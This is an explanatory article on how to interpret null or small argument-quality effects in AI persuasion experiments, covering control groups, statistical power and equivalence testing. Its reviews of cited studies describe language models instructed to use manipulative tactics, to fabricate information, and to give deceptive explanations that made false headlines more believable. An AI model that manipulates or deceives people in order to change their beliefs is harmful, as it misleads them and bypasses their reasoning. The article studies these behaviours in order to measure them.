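# How to Interpret Small or Null Argument-Quality Effects in AI Persuasion Experiments

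## What does an argument-quality experiment test?

In an argument-quality experiment, researchers argue for the same conclusion with good reasons in one version and poor reasons in another, then compare how much each version persuades its audience. Social psychologists developed the method to study speeches and advertisements. Researchers now also apply it to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. These systems can change people's minds, and the experiment is meant to show whether the reasons they give are responsible.

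In the full design, researchers randomly assign each participant to read a strong message, a weak message or no relevant message. Participants then report an attitude (such as how much they favour a policy) or a belief (such as how likely they think a claim is), often on a scale from 0 to 100. Because assignment is random, the groups should be similar on average in age, politics and prior opinion, so a difference in their average answers that is too large to be due to chance must come from the messages. "Argument quality" means how good the reasons in a message are, by a standard that each study has to state.

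*Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion* (Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman, 1981) reports a widely copied argument-quality experiment. The researchers played 145 University of Missouri undergraduates a taped argument that seniors should have to pass a comprehensive exam in their major before graduating. The students thought they were rating the tape's broadcast quality. The strong version gave statistics and data, for instance that such exams had reversed a decline in test scores at other universities. The weak version relied on opinion and anecdote, such as that a friend of the author's had taken such an exam and now had a prestigious academic job. On an attitude index centred on zero, students who heard the strong version averaged 0.36 and those who heard the weak version averaged −0.36.

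Both tapes were the same length and contained eight arguments each, because listeners can be impressed by the number of arguments without weighing any of them. An earlier experiment by the psychologist Shelly Chaiken had compared two arguments with six. *Access to attitude relevant information in memory as a determinant of persuasion* (Wood, Kallgren and Priesler, 1985) describes this rule of thumb as "length implies strength", and adds that people often notice differences in quality only when they assess the content with care. Petty and colleagues reasoned that, with the number of arguments fixed, quality could affect the students' attitudes only if the students thought about the merits of what they heard.

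### The elaboration likelihood model

That reasoning belongs to a wider theory, the elaboration likelihood model, which Petty and Cacioppo (1986) set out in seven postulates in *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion*. They wanted to explain why almost every variable, even a speaker's expertise, had increased persuasion in some experiments, reduced it in others and made no difference in the rest. They proposed that people think more about some messages than others. They call this thinking "elaboration" and place it on a continuum from no thought about the arguments to full scrutiny of every one. How much a reader elaborates depends on motivation, such as whether the topic matters to them, and on ability, such as whether they know enough and are free from distraction.

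Readers who think hard take what Petty and Cacioppo call the central route. They compare the arguments with what they already know, so good arguments lead to favourable thoughts and then agreement, while poor ones provoke objections. Readers who think little take the peripheral route and rely on cues such as an expert source, a likeable face or the message's length. Petty and Cacioppo compare two students taking a multiple-choice exam, one who works out each answer from what he has studied and one who hasn't studied and relies on rules such as "a" seldom being the right answer. The model predicts that attitudes formed by the central route will last longer, guide behaviour better and hold up better against later counter-arguments. It also predicts that argument quality will matter more to people with a personal stake in the issue, a prediction with a long experimental record and somewhat mixed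 results.

The two routes differ in how much effort goes into the arguments, not in how rational the thinking is. Petty and Cacioppo say that the diligent student's thinking need not be logical or rational. The peripheral route can also involve a fair amount of inference. For example, a listener may accept a message after concluding that the speaker is credible because he is arguing against his own interests. Petty and Cacioppo still class this as peripheral because the listener puts no effort into the arguments themselves. In *Argumentation studies and dual-process models of persuasion*, the communication scholar Daniel O'Keefe says that trusting a credible source is arguably very rational when knowledge is so specialised. He adds that models of this kind imply that argument quality makes less difference when people think little, not that it makes none.

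### From "no quality effect" to "the AI bypassed reason"

*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed et al., 2024) distinguishes rational persuasion, which appeals to reason, evidence and sound argument, from manipulation, which exploits biases and mental shortcuts in a way that diminishes a person's cognitive autonomy. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind study, builds on that distinction. By its definition, rational persuasion succeeds only if the evidence withstands the person's scrutiny, whereas manipulation circumvents or degrades the capacity to reason.

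Persuasion and manipulation are easier to tell apart in theory than in an experiment. Akbulut and colleagues ran nine experiments with 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India, most of whom discussed a policy, an investment or a food supplement with the model Gemini 3 Pro. Participants rated their view on a 0–100 scale before and after. A change in that rating doesn't show what caused it, so the researchers call their outcome "persuasive" efficacy, not "manipulative" efficacy. Counting manipulative tactics in the model's text didn't reveal the cause either. In the policy conversations, explicit instructions to use such tactics raised the share of responses containing at least one from 8.8 to 30.3 percent, but there was no statistically detectable difference in how many people changed their views with and without those instructions.

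Varying the reasons looks like a way through. If rational persuasion requires evidence that survives scrutiny, worse evidence ought to persuade less, and an experimenter can check whether it does. Akbulut and colleagues did not vary argument quality, but other researchers on AI persuasion have. When the strong and weak versions come out level, a tempting argument runs as follows:

1. The AI's message changed people's minds.
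2. The strong and weak versions changed them by the same amount.
3. If the reasons had done the work, better reasons would have changed them more.
4. So something other than the reasons did the work, and the influence bypassed people's capacity to weigh reasons.

This is not the inference that Petty and colleagues drew in 1981. They held that quality can matter only if people think about the merits of the arguments, which allows a step from a quality effect to the presence of thought. The argument above goes the other way, from no quality effect to no engagement with reasons. Compare a smoke alarm that rings only when there is smoke. Ringing means smoke. Silence means clear air only if the alarm works, and the battery may be flat. For the experiment, "the alarm works" comes to at least five premises, which people who make the argument seldom state:

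- The study could detect a difference. Researchers never observe that two versions work equally well. They observe two averages from limited samples, and in a small sample a real difference can disappear among the ordinary variation between people.
- There was room for a difference. If the weak version has already taken most readers close to the top of the scale, the strong version cannot take them much further.
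- The arguments really differed. Arguments that the researchers consider weak may strike participants as perfectly decent, and the usual method of sorting them, by the thoughts they provoke in a pretest, has critics, as *The Importance and Use of Normative Criteria to Manipulate Argument Quality* makes clear.
- The readers were attending. Someone who skims the text to collect a survey fee cannot respond to the quality of reasons that he has not taken in.
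- The topic was typical. Equal effects on one policy question may reflect something odd about that question.

Different problems undermine different steps of the argument. A study too small to detect a difference does not adequately support line 2. If participants' views had no room to move, the arguments did not really differ in quality, or participants were not paying attention, line 2 may be true but line 3 fails, because better reasons would have made no visible difference even to people who respond to reasons. If the topic is atypical, the argument holds only for that topic. In the second half of line 4, getting from "not moved by the reasons" to "bypassed the capacity to weigh reasons" requires an account of what bypassing is, which data cannot supply.

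### Why the design needs a no-message control

Line 1 also needs evidence, and the comparison between strong and weak messages does not provide it. The persuasive effect of a message is the average attitude of the people who received it minus the average attitude of the people who received no relevant message. The quality effect is the persuasive effect of the strong version minus that of the weak version. Write S, W and C for the averages of the strong, weak and control groups, and the quality effect is

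(S − C) − (W − C) = S − W.

The control group's average cancels out, so a researcher can calculate the quality effect without a control group and may well omit one to save money.

Suppose one experiment concerns a congestion charge and another concerns school uniforms, both on a scale from 0 to 100, with these averages:

| Topic | No message | Weak | Strong | Persuasive effect, weak | Persuasive effect, strong | Quality effect |
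|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Congestion charge | 50 | 60 | 61 | 10 | 11 | 1 |
| School uniforms | 50 | 50.5 | 51.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1 |

The quality effect is 1 point for both topics. On the congestion charge, the strong message moved readers 11 points and the weak one moved them 10, about 91 percent as much, so the persuasion hardly depended on the quality of the reasons. On school uniforms, hardly anyone moved, but two thirds of that small effect disappeared when the reasons got worse, which if anything looks like sensitivity to reasons. Without a control group, a study would show the same 1-point difference for both topics, and researchers could not distinguish the two cases.

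The difference between strong and weak messages is harder to interpret if a weak message can push people away from its conclusion. This is plausible because Petty and colleagues chose their weak arguments from a pool that had mostly provoked counterarguments in a pretest. The difference may then mean that the strong version persuaded people, that the weak version pushed them away, or both.

They added their own control group at the suggestion of the journal's reviewers, using data collected from 18 more students about two years after the main experiment. The tests of the main hypotheses did not use or need this group, because those hypotheses concerned differences between groups that had all heard a message. But a control group is needed to measure how much of a message's persuasive effect remains when its reasons are poor.

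The control also has to avoid favouring one side. Akbulut and colleagues compared conversations with the model against a set of information cards that also leaned towards one side. This comparison suits their purpose of testing whether a conversation persuades more than static text, but it does not measure a persuasive effect in the sense used here. In their health experiments, people who talked to the model without the instruction to manipulate were less likely to strengthen an existing preference than people who read the cards. The model may have weakened those preferences, or it may have strengthened them by less than the cards did, and we can't tell which from a comparison with a one-sided baseline.

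Asking people for their view before the message, as Akbulut and colleagues did, only partly substitutes for a control group, because people's views can shift just from spending ten minutes thinking about a subject. A control group that answers the same questions at the same times shows how much views would have changed without the message. Petty and colleagues worried about this kind of shift even in their control group, so they placed the exam question among several other campus issues to keep students from dwelling on it.

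All these averages are estimates, and three statistics help readers judge how far to trust them. The standard deviation measures how widely individual answers vary around their average. The standard error measures how much an estimate would typically vary if researchers repeated the study with new participants. For one group's average, it is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of people in the group. A 95 percent confidence interval extends about two standard errors either side of the estimate, and about 95 out of 100 intervals built this way contain the true value.

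*Central and Peripheral Routes to Advertising Effectiveness* (Petty, Cacioppo and Schumann, 1983) illustrates these terms. Students saw an advertisement for a fictitious disposable razor and rated the product from −4 to +4. The strong version claimed twice as many close shaves as the nearest competitor, while the weak version said that the razor floats. Among students who had little reason to care about razors and whose advertisement featured sports celebrities, about 20 saw each version. Their average rating was 1.85 for the strong version, with a standard deviation of 1.59, and 1.21 for the weak version, with a standard deviation of 2.28. Dividing each standard deviation by the square root of 20 gives standard errors of 0.36 and 0.51. The difference between the averages is 0.64, and its standard error is the square root of 0.36² + 0.51², or about 0.62. The confidence interval runs from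 about −0.6 to 1.9.

That interval includes zero, so the result is null, meaning that the estimate cannot be distinguished from zero. The interval also includes 1.08, the difference the same two sets of claims produced among students who cared equally little about razors but saw ordinary citizens instead of celebrities. When Petty, Cacioppo and Schumann analysed both groups together, about 80 students in all, the strong claims did better than the weak ones by more than chance would readily explain.

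## What have AI persuasion experiments found when the reasons were varied?

In the razor experiment, all the students who saw the strong advertisement read the same claims, because the researchers had written them in advance. A chatbot writes its own messages and adapts them to each reply, so researchers who study AI persuasion often vary its instructions instead. They have told models to leave out facts, to include many of them or to make them up, and they have sorted AI-written explanations by whether the logic holds. None of these experiments compared good reasons with poor ones for the same conclusion while keeping the number of arguments equal, as Petty and colleagues did in 1981, so they provide only indirect evidence about the quality effect.

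### Persuasion without facts

In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) studied why conversations with AI reduce belief in conspiracy theories. They recruited American adults online and asked them to describe a conspiracy theory they found credible and explain why. A language model restated each belief in one sentence, which the participant rated from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). The researchers kept only people who rated theirs 50 or more. These participants then exchanged three rounds of messages with OpenAI's GPT-4, which had instructions to talk them out of the theory. Afterward, they rated the sentence again.

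In the first study, Costello and colleagues randomly assigned 1,290 participants to this baseline conversation or to one of seven variations on it. In the variation called No Facts, they told GPT-4 to persuade without counterevidence, alternative explanations or any other appeal to reason, though it still had to make clear that it thought the theory was false. The table shows the baseline and the five variations that changed what the AI said or how the researchers presented it, with differences adjusted for participants' starting beliefs.

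| Conversation | Fall in belief (points) | Difference from baseline | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline: persuade with reasons and evidence | 10.9 | – | – |
| No Facts: persuade without reasons or evidence | 3.8 | −7.2 | −11.4 to −2.8 |
| Just-the-Facts: inform rather than persuade | 11.6 | +0.6 | −3.7 to 4.9 |
| Concise: keep replies as short as possible | 13.8 | +2.7 | −1.5 to 6.9 |
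| Adversarial: participants expect a debate | 11.9 | +0.7 | −3.6 to 4.9 |
| Overt: participants know the AI wants to persuade them | 9.1 | −1.8 | −6.1 to 2.5 |

A 95 percent credible interval is the Bayesian counterpart of a confidence interval. Given the data and the model's starting assumptions, the true difference has a 95 percent probability of lying inside it. Only the No Facts interval excludes zero. Among participants who started above the midpoint of the scale, 16.5 percent ended below it after the baseline conversation, compared with 5.7 percent after No Facts. The remaining two variations, which changed how the researchers measured belief, made no detectable difference either.

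The other features may still matter. The interval for Overt includes a loss of 6.1 points, more than half of the baseline effect. Costello and colleagues also acknowledge that their comparisons could reliably detect only large differences.

The first study had no control group, so something other than the AI's message may have caused part of the 3.8-point fall after No Facts. In a second study, with 903 participants and the newer model GPT-5.2, Costello and colleagues added a control group that chatted with the AI about unrelated topics, such as cats and dogs. Belief fell by 1.4 points in that group and by 14.6 points after the baseline conversation. If belief would also have fallen by 1.4 points without persuasion in the first study, the persuasive effect there was about 9.5 points for the baseline and 2.4 points for No Facts. The AI would then have kept about a quarter of its persuasive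 effect without facts or reasoning, though this estimate is rough because the control group comes from a different study.

A control group is useful because AI text does not always persuade. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-4's texts on ten divisive political issues changed attitudes no more than neutral text did.

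The second study also included a group that read a single AI message tailored to their stated reasons. Their belief fell by 11.8 points. Costello and colleagues estimate that the single message kept 79 percent of the full conversation's effect, with an interval from 58 to 101 percent. This is useful for planning argument-quality experiments because the arguments in one message are much easier to control than those in a live conversation.

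### Why No Facts is not a weak-argument condition

Petty and colleagues' weak tape still gave eight arguments for the exam, whereas the AI in the No Facts condition replaced arguments with other material. Costello and colleagues had a language model rate the strategies in the AI's first messages. Compared with the baseline, No Facts messages scored 1.9 standard deviations lower on facts and evidence and 1.8 standard deviations higher on stories, metaphors and examples. In 91 percent of the No Facts messages, the AI asked participants to think about the people affected by the events in question, such as the victims of the September 11 attacks. The average No Facts conversation contained 0.7 specific empirical claims, compared with about 13 in the other conditions.

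These additions could have biased the comparison in either direction. If the stories and appeals to empathy helped to persuade people, removing the evidence alone would have reduced persuasion by more than 7 points, and if they annoyed people, by less. Costello and colleagues also point out that the instruction removed several things together, including facts, citations and precision, so the result does not show which mattered.

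A bigger obstacle to reading the result as a quality effect is that persuasion could fall sharply when the reasons are removed even if their quality had no effect. For example, a reader might believe any claim with a precise number in it, relevant or not. The baseline conversation would persuade this reader more than No Facts because it contains more numbers, but strong and weak statistics would be equally persuasive. No Facts is good evidence that the factual and argumentative content accounts for much of the persuasion in these conversations, but it can't show whether people distinguish good content from bad.

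Costello and colleagues also examined whether what the AI said was related to how much people's beliefs changed. With the condition and the other strategies held constant, each additional standard deviation of facts and evidence in the first message was associated with a further 4.9-point fall in belief (95 percent confidence interval 2.3 to 7.3). The associations for rapport, stories and appeals to empathy were close to zero. This analysis is correlational. Because the AI was answering each participant's own reasons, it may have offered more evidence against conspiracy theories that were easier to rebut, and people may also have given up those theories more easily.

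The same pattern may extend to elections. Costello and colleagues cite work by Lin and colleagues (2025), who found that AI canvassers in Canada and Poland became much less persuasive when they could not make factual claims.

### More facts and more detail

If removing facts weakens persuasion, adding them might strengthen it. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments that tested this, among other things, with 76,977 adults in Britain. Each participant talked to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. The researchers measured the persuasive effect on a 0–100 scale, relative to a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

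For each conversation, Hackenburg and colleagues randomly gave the model one of eight prompts. In the basic prompt, they told it only to be as persuasive as it could. In the information prompt, they told it to concentrate on facts and evidence, and in the others they recommended techniques such as storytelling or moral reframing (presenting a policy in terms of the listener's own values). The information prompt moved opinion the most, by 10.6 points compared with 8.3 for the basic prompt, a difference of 2.3 points with an interval from 1.8 to 2.8. Moral reframing moved opinion less than the basic prompt did.

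Because Hackenburg and colleagues assigned the prompts at random, the information prompt must have caused the extra persuasion. It is harder to say which feature of the conversations was responsible. The researchers' main candidate is information density, the number of fact-checkable claims in a conversation. Prompts that led to denser conversations also tended to persuade more, by 0.30 points for each extra claim (0.23 to 0.38). The average correlation was 0.76, with a wide interval of 0.05 to 0.99. But the researchers did not randomise the number of claims, and a model that concentrates on evidence may also sound more authoritative, stick more closely to the topic or give clearer explanations.

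Two other results suggest that persuasion depends on more than the number of claims. In the first, Hackenburg and colleagues trained a second model to pick, from at least 12 candidate replies, the one most likely to persuade. In Meta's open Llama models, this raised persuasion by 2.3 points but added only 1.15 claims per conversation. At 0.30 points per claim, the added claims would account for about 0.35 of the 2.3 points.

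The other result comes from the Concise condition in the conspiracy study, where shorter replies cut the number of claims per conversation from 26.2 to 17.7. At 0.30 points per claim, that would be expected to reduce persuasion by about 2.6 points. Instead, the estimated effect rose by 2.7 points, and the interval extended no further down than a 1.5-point loss. The comparison is rough because the two teams counted claims differently and studied different kinds of belief. Still, the result fits a suggestion by Costello and colleagues that persuasion may depend on finding the right counterevidence rather than supplying a lot of it.

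In any case, more claims are not the same as better reasons. Information density measures quantity, which Petty and colleagues deliberately held fixed.

*How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025) varied how much support the AI's answers contained. The researchers asked 304 Americans to judge 24 statements each, half factual claims and half opinions, on a slider from 0 to 100. After each judgment, participants read an AI answer and could move the slider again. Low-detail answers contained one citation, one key fact and at most one statistic. High-detail answers contained at least two of each. The researchers also varied the tone, using hedges such as "I'm not sure", assertive phrases such as "undoubtedly", or neither.

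In hedged answers, high detail moved people 3.72 points further towards the AI's position (standard error 1.16, 95 percent confidence interval about 1.4 to 6.0). This figure covers hedged answers only, because the statistical model lets the effect of detail differ by tone and uses hedged answers as its point of comparison. Wu and colleagues call it a main effect, which would mean the effect averaged over all three tones. They found no significant evidence that the effect differed in the other two tones.

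The averages would normally help to settle this, but the paper prints 11.6 points for both high and low detail, evidently by mistake. The missing number can be estimated from the other averages. Participants moved 15.4 points on factual claims and 10.9 on opinions, or about 13.2 overall. They saw equal numbers of high-detail and low-detail answers, so if 11.6 is the low-detail average, the high-detail average should be about 14.7. The average effect of detail would then be about 3 points, not far from the published estimate.

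Extra detail can improve an argument, for example by adding a second independent source for a surprising claim. It also makes the answer longer and makes it look more scholarly, and the experiment does not separate these effects. The low-detail answers did not contain bad reasons either. On the factual claims, the AI always gave the correct answer with a source, so Wu and colleagues compared a well-supported answer with a more fully supported one.

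Tone mattered at least as much as detail. Removing the hedges moved people 5.84 points further towards the AI's position (standard error 1.16), even though the facts stayed the same. Hedges are also information, and a sensible reader should give less weight to an answer whose source expresses doubt about it, so this result doesn't show that people respond to style rather than substance.

### False reasons

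On many accounts, an argument that rests on a false claim is a bad one, however well it reads. By that standard, Hackenburg and colleagues seem to have found that worse reasons persuade more. When they gave the information prompt to a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o released in March 2025, only 62 percent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent under the other prompts. Yet this combination of model and prompt was one of the most persuasive they tested.

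The percentages don't show how much the number of claims changed. This model made more than 25 claims per conversation with the information prompt and fewer than 10 with the others. That is roughly 15 accurate and 10 inaccurate claims with the information prompt, against fewer than 8 accurate and about 2 inaccurate without it. People in the information group heard more false claims but also about twice as many true ones, and either increase could have changed their views. Across all their conditions, Hackenburg and colleagues found no sign that inaccurate claims added to persuasion after accounting for the total number of claims.

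In one part of the second experiment, they also tried to vary accuracy itself by telling the largest Llama model to use fabricated information and comparing it with the same model under the ordinary information prompt. The fabricating version was 0.73 points less persuasive. The p-value was 0.157, so if fabrication made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 16 times in 100. The estimate and p-value together imply a 95 percent interval from about 1.7 points less persuasive to 0.3 points more.

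The instruction to fabricate raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points, or about one claim in 40, so even a participant who spotted every falsehood would have had very little difference to react to. This null result therefore doesn't show that true and false reasons work about equally well.

Even a larger difference in accuracy would leave a problem, because an invented statistic can look exactly like a real one. Someone who changes her mind on hearing that a policy cut hospital waiting times by a third is responding to a reason, even if the AI made up the figure and she has no way of knowing this during a short online survey. Truth may therefore be a poor standard for testing whether people respond to reasons, even if it is the right one for judging what an AI says.

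Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues at MIT (2024) also studied false reasons in *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI*. They analysed ratings from 1,192 Americans, who each rated 20 news headlines or trivia statements from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). Participants then saw an AI's verdict on each statement and could revise their rating. Some were randomly assigned to see only the verdicts, while others also saw a short explanation written by GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. About half of the explanations were deceptive, arguing that a true statement was false or that a false one was true.

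The explanations made deceptive verdicts more persuasive. When the AI called a false headline true without explaining why, belief in the headline rose by 0.71 points, and an explanation added a further 0.32. Danry and colleagues also report that deceptive explanations changed ratings more than honest ones did, by 0.40 points for true headlines and 0.29 for false ones.

An honest and a deceptive explanation of the same headline argue for opposite conclusions, whereas an argument-quality experiment holds the conclusion fixed. This last comparison therefore doesn't show that bad reasons beat good ones. Someone who already believes a true headline has much more room to change her belief when a deceptive AI disagrees with her than when an honest one agrees. The researchers also measured the absolute size of the change, so a participant who moved away from the AI's verdict counted the same as one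 who moved towards it.

### Reasons that do not support the conclusion

Danry and colleagues also compared logically valid explanations with invalid ones. An explanation was valid if its truth would guarantee that the AI's verdict was true. This second comparison is closer to a test of argument quality. If people notice whether reasons support a conclusion, invalid explanations should persuade less.

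When the deceptive AI argued that false headlines were true, invalid explanations left belief 0.35 points lower than valid ones (p = 0.02, which implies an interval from about 0.06 to 0.64 points lower). One sentence in the paper says that invalid explanations increased belief in false headlines, but the heading above it and the negative coefficient both indicate a decrease. For true headlines, invalid explanations left belief 0.31 points lower (p = 0.13), but here the AI was arguing that the headlines were false, so lower belief means more persuasion. Taken at face value, worse logic made the AI less persuasive about false headlines and, if anything, more persuasive about true ones.

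Both estimates are less certain than their p-values suggest. The researchers had only 28 headlines, with one deceptive explanation for each, so valid and invalid explanations always concerned different headlines, and the ones with invalid explanations may have been harder to believe. Their analysis also treats all the ratings as independent, even though each person gave 20 of them and many people rated the same headlines. Ratings from the same person or of the same headline tend to be similar, and ignoring this usually makes results look more precise than they are. The researchers also standardised their measure of validity, so 0.35 may be the change for one standard deviation of validity rather than the full difference between valid and invalid explanations.

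It also matters how bad the invalid explanations were. MIT Media Lab's *Deceptive Reasoning by AI Can Amplify Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), which summarises a later version of the study with nearly 600 participants, describes them as unrelated to the news title. Noticing that an explanation is off topic takes much less thought than spotting a subtle fallacy. A cleaner experiment would pair every headline with both a valid and an invalid explanation, matched for length and relevance, and randomise which one each participant reads.

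### Good arguments and the AI label

Argument quality might also affect how people react when they learn that an AI wrote a text. Ji and Zhang ran three studies of AI-written and human-written texts that debunk health misinformation. The AI texts did better on two of Aristotle's three modes of persuasion, logos (reasoning) and pathos (emotion), and worse on the third, ethos (the speaker's credibility). The label "AI-written" made both kinds of text seem less persuasive, while argument quality improved how people perceived the AI texts.

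The labelling comparison measured perceived persuasiveness, meaning how persuasive a text seems to its readers, and not whether it changed their minds. A reader can admire the case for a vaccine and still decline the vaccine, or be persuaded by a leaflet she doesn't think much of. Ji and Zhang found a link between argument quality and people's opinion of a text, but they did not estimate how much more a strong version would change beliefs than a weak one.

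The distinction may explain why a study of actual attitude change found a different result for labels. *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* reports that telling Americans a policy message came from an AI did not substantially change how much it persuaded them. The researchers suggest that the label may have had little effect because their messages were deliberately logical and based on evidence. They had no poorly argued messages for comparison, so this remains a guess. Testing it would require strong and weak versions of each message, with and without the label.

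### The estimates side by side

In the table below, a positive number means the version with more or better reasons persuaded more. The intervals for fabrication, detail and validity were calculated from published standard errors or p-values. Only the last three comparisons with estimates use the researchers' own definition of better and worse support, and only the two on validity concern whether the reasons support the conclusion.

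| Experiment | What the researchers varied | Does it count as argument quality? | Quality effect or nearest equivalent | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Costello and colleagues, No Facts | Reasons and evidence, replaced by stories and appeals to empathy | Only partly: it removes reasons instead of weakening them | 7.2 points out of 100 | 2.8 to 11.4 |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, information prompt | An instruction to concentrate on facts and evidence | Only partly: claims became more numerous but often less accurate | 2.3 points out of 100 | 1.8 to 2.8 |
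| Hackenburg and colleagues, fabrication | An instruction to make up information | Yes, if truth is the standard, but accuracy hardly changed | 0.7 points out of 100 | −0.3 to 1.7 |
| Wu and colleagues | Number of facts, citations and statistics | Only partly: quantity and length changed too | 3.7 points out of 100 | 1.4 to 6.0 |
| Danry and colleagues, false headlines | Logical validity of deceptive explanations | Yes, but the explanations concerned different headlines | 0.35 on a 1–5 scale | 0.06 to 0.64 |
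| Danry and colleagues, true headlines | Logical validity of deceptive explanations | Yes, with the same weakness | −0.31 on a 1–5 scale | −0.71 to 0.09 |
| Ji and Zhang | AI label, studied alongside argument quality | Yes, but the outcome was perceived persuasiveness | No estimate of belief change | – |

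## Was the study large enough to find a difference?

Costello and colleagues needed only 129 people in their No Facts group to show that removing facts and reasoning reduces an AI's persuasive effect by about 7 points. Giving the AI poor reasons instead of good ones would probably reduce the effect by less, since poor reasons can persuade people too. A study can therefore be large enough to show that an AI persuades people but far too small to show that the quality of its reasons matters.

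The quality effect is harder to detect than the effect of a message compared with no message, because it is the difference between two messages that may both persuade. In the congestion-charge example, the strong message beat no message by 11 points and the weak message by 1. If the three groups are the same size, both comparisons have about the same standard error, so the 1-point difference is much harder to distinguish from chance.

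### The smallest detectable difference

Statistical power is the probability that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. Researchers usually aim for 80 percent, and they count an effect as detected if the 95 percent confidence interval excludes zero, which happens when the estimate is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true effect were exactly that large, about half of all studies would miss it, because about half of the estimates would fall below the true value. For 80 percent power, the true effect has to be 0.84 standard errors larger than that, or 2.8 standard errors from zero.

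With n people in each of two groups, the standard error of the difference is SD × √(2/n), so

smallest detectable difference = 2.8 × SD × √(2/n).

Suppose the standard deviation is 20 points on a 0–100 scale and each group has 200 people. The standard error is 2 points and the smallest detectable difference is 5.6. This study would almost certainly detect a 10-point persuasive effect, for which 63 people per group would give 80 percent power. Its power is about 70 percent for a true 5-point quality effect and 17 percent for a 2-point one. If better reasons added 2 points, about five out of six such studies would produce a null result. Detecting that effect with 80 percent power would take about 1,570 people per group, because halving the difference quadruples the number of people required. The formula accounts for variation between people but not between topics.

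The ratings from students who saw sports celebrities advertise a razor are a real example. With about 20 people per version of the ad and a standard error of 0.62, the smallest detectable difference was about 1.7 points on a scale from −4 to +4. Among students who saw ordinary citizens in the ad, argument quality made a difference of 1.08 points. If the true effect had been that size in the celebrity group, the power to detect it would have been only about 40 percent.

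Low power also distorts positive results. In the example with 200 people per group, an estimate has to exceed 3.9 points to be statistically significant. If the true quality effect is 2 points, every significant estimate in the right direction will be almost twice the true effect or larger. A researcher who plans the next study around one of these published estimates will recruit too few people.

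### How a rating before the message helps

Researchers can also increase power by reducing the standard deviation. Someone who starts at 90 on a belief scale will usually finish higher than someone who starts at 60, whichever message they read. If participants rate their view beforehand, a statistical model can remove this predictable variation. What remains is the residual standard deviation, and this is the number to put in the formula. If r is the correlation between the ratings before and after the message, then

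residual SD = SD × √(1 − r²),

and the study needs fewer people by a share of r².

After the baseline conversation in the first conspiracy study, belief ratings had a standard deviation of 24.6. The standard errors that Costello and colleagues report imply a standard deviation of about 20 after adjusting for the first rating, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.58 between the two ratings. This adjustment reduces the number of people needed to detect a 2-point difference by about a third, from about 2,370 per group to 1,570. Costello and colleagues kept only people who started in the upper half of the scale, which probably weakened the correlation, so the reduction might be larger in a study of people with a wider range of views.

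A study can have enough power for one comparison and too little for another. In *Dialogue Design Shapes the Intergroup Attitudinal Effects of AI-Assisted Political Argumentation*, Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues (2026) had 527 Americans argue for or against their own political views. Of these, 469 argued with a chatbot and 58 wrote an essay alone. The researchers planned the sample to compare versions of the chatbot conversation, and they describe the study as underpowered for strong claims about the benefit of having an AI partner. The standard error of the difference between two groups is SD × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂), so the smaller group limits the precision. Comparing 469 people with 58 gives a standard error about 50% larger than comparing two halves of the 469. Many argument-quality experiments have the opposite problem, with enough people to compare AI with no AI but too few to compare one AI message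 with another.

### Does quality matter more to some readers than others?

The elaboration likelihood model predicts a larger quality effect among readers with a stake in the issue. To test this, researchers estimate the quality effect among these readers and subtract the effect among the rest. Statisticians call this difference an interaction.

If half of the same 400 people are involved and half are not, and each half is split between the strong and weak versions, each quality effect rests on 100 people per version and has a standard error of 2.8 points. The difference between the two quality effects has a standard error of √(2.8² + 2.8²), or 4 points, twice that of the overall quality effect. Detecting an interaction as large as the overall effect therefore takes four times as many people, and detecting one half as large takes sixteen times as many. The statistician Andrew Gelman (2018),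 in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction*, calculates that a study with 80 percent power for an overall effect has only 10 percent power for an interaction half that size. The few significant results from such a study would overestimate the interaction more than threefold on average.

The figure of sixteen depends on what "half as large" means. Suppose the quality effect averages 4 points. If it is 5 among involved readers and 3 among the rest, the interaction is 2 points and needs sixteen times the sample that the overall effect needs. If the effects are 6 and 2, the interaction is 4 points and needs four times the sample. If they are 8 and 0, the interaction is 8 points and needs no more people than the overall effect. Gelman's 2023 post explaining the rule works through the same three patterns and treats the first as a reasonable default. O'Keefe reads the persuasion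 models as implying that quality makes less difference, but still some, to people who think little, which suggests that researchers shouldn't count on the 8-and-0 pattern.

A similar calculation on the research-methods blog Data Colada starts from an earlier two-group study that found an effect. If a new study adds two groups in which the effect is 70 percent smaller, each of its four groups needs four times as many people as each original group. If the original study had 100 participants, the new one would need 800.

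Data Colada also warns against claiming an interaction because one effect is significant and the other isn't. In the 400-person study, a quality effect of 6 points among involved readers would be significant, and an effect of 4 points among the other readers would not. But the difference between these effects is 2 points with a standard error of 4, so there is hardly any evidence that the effect of quality differs between the two groups.

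### Three ways to show that a difference is small

A null result alone cannot show that argument quality makes no difference. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) reports that 108 articles in one social psychology journal used the words "no effect", and that nearly all of them based that conclusion on a nonsignificant result. No statistical test can show that an effect is exactly zero. At best, researchers can show that it is probably smaller than a stated margin.

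*Making 'null effects' informative* (Harms and Lakens, 2018) no longer recommends using a power calculation to interpret a null result, because the calculation ignores what the study found. Researchers used to reason that if a study had high power to detect a 5.6-point difference and found nothing significant, the true difference was probably smaller than 5.6. But if the estimate is 3.8 points with a standard error of 2, the result is null and the 95 percent confidence interval runs from −0.1 to 7.7, which includes 5.6.

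A better method is to compare the interval with the margin. If researchers decide that a quality effect under 3 points is too small to matter, an interval from −1 to 2 supports the claim that quality makes little difference, while one from −2 to 6 is inconclusive.

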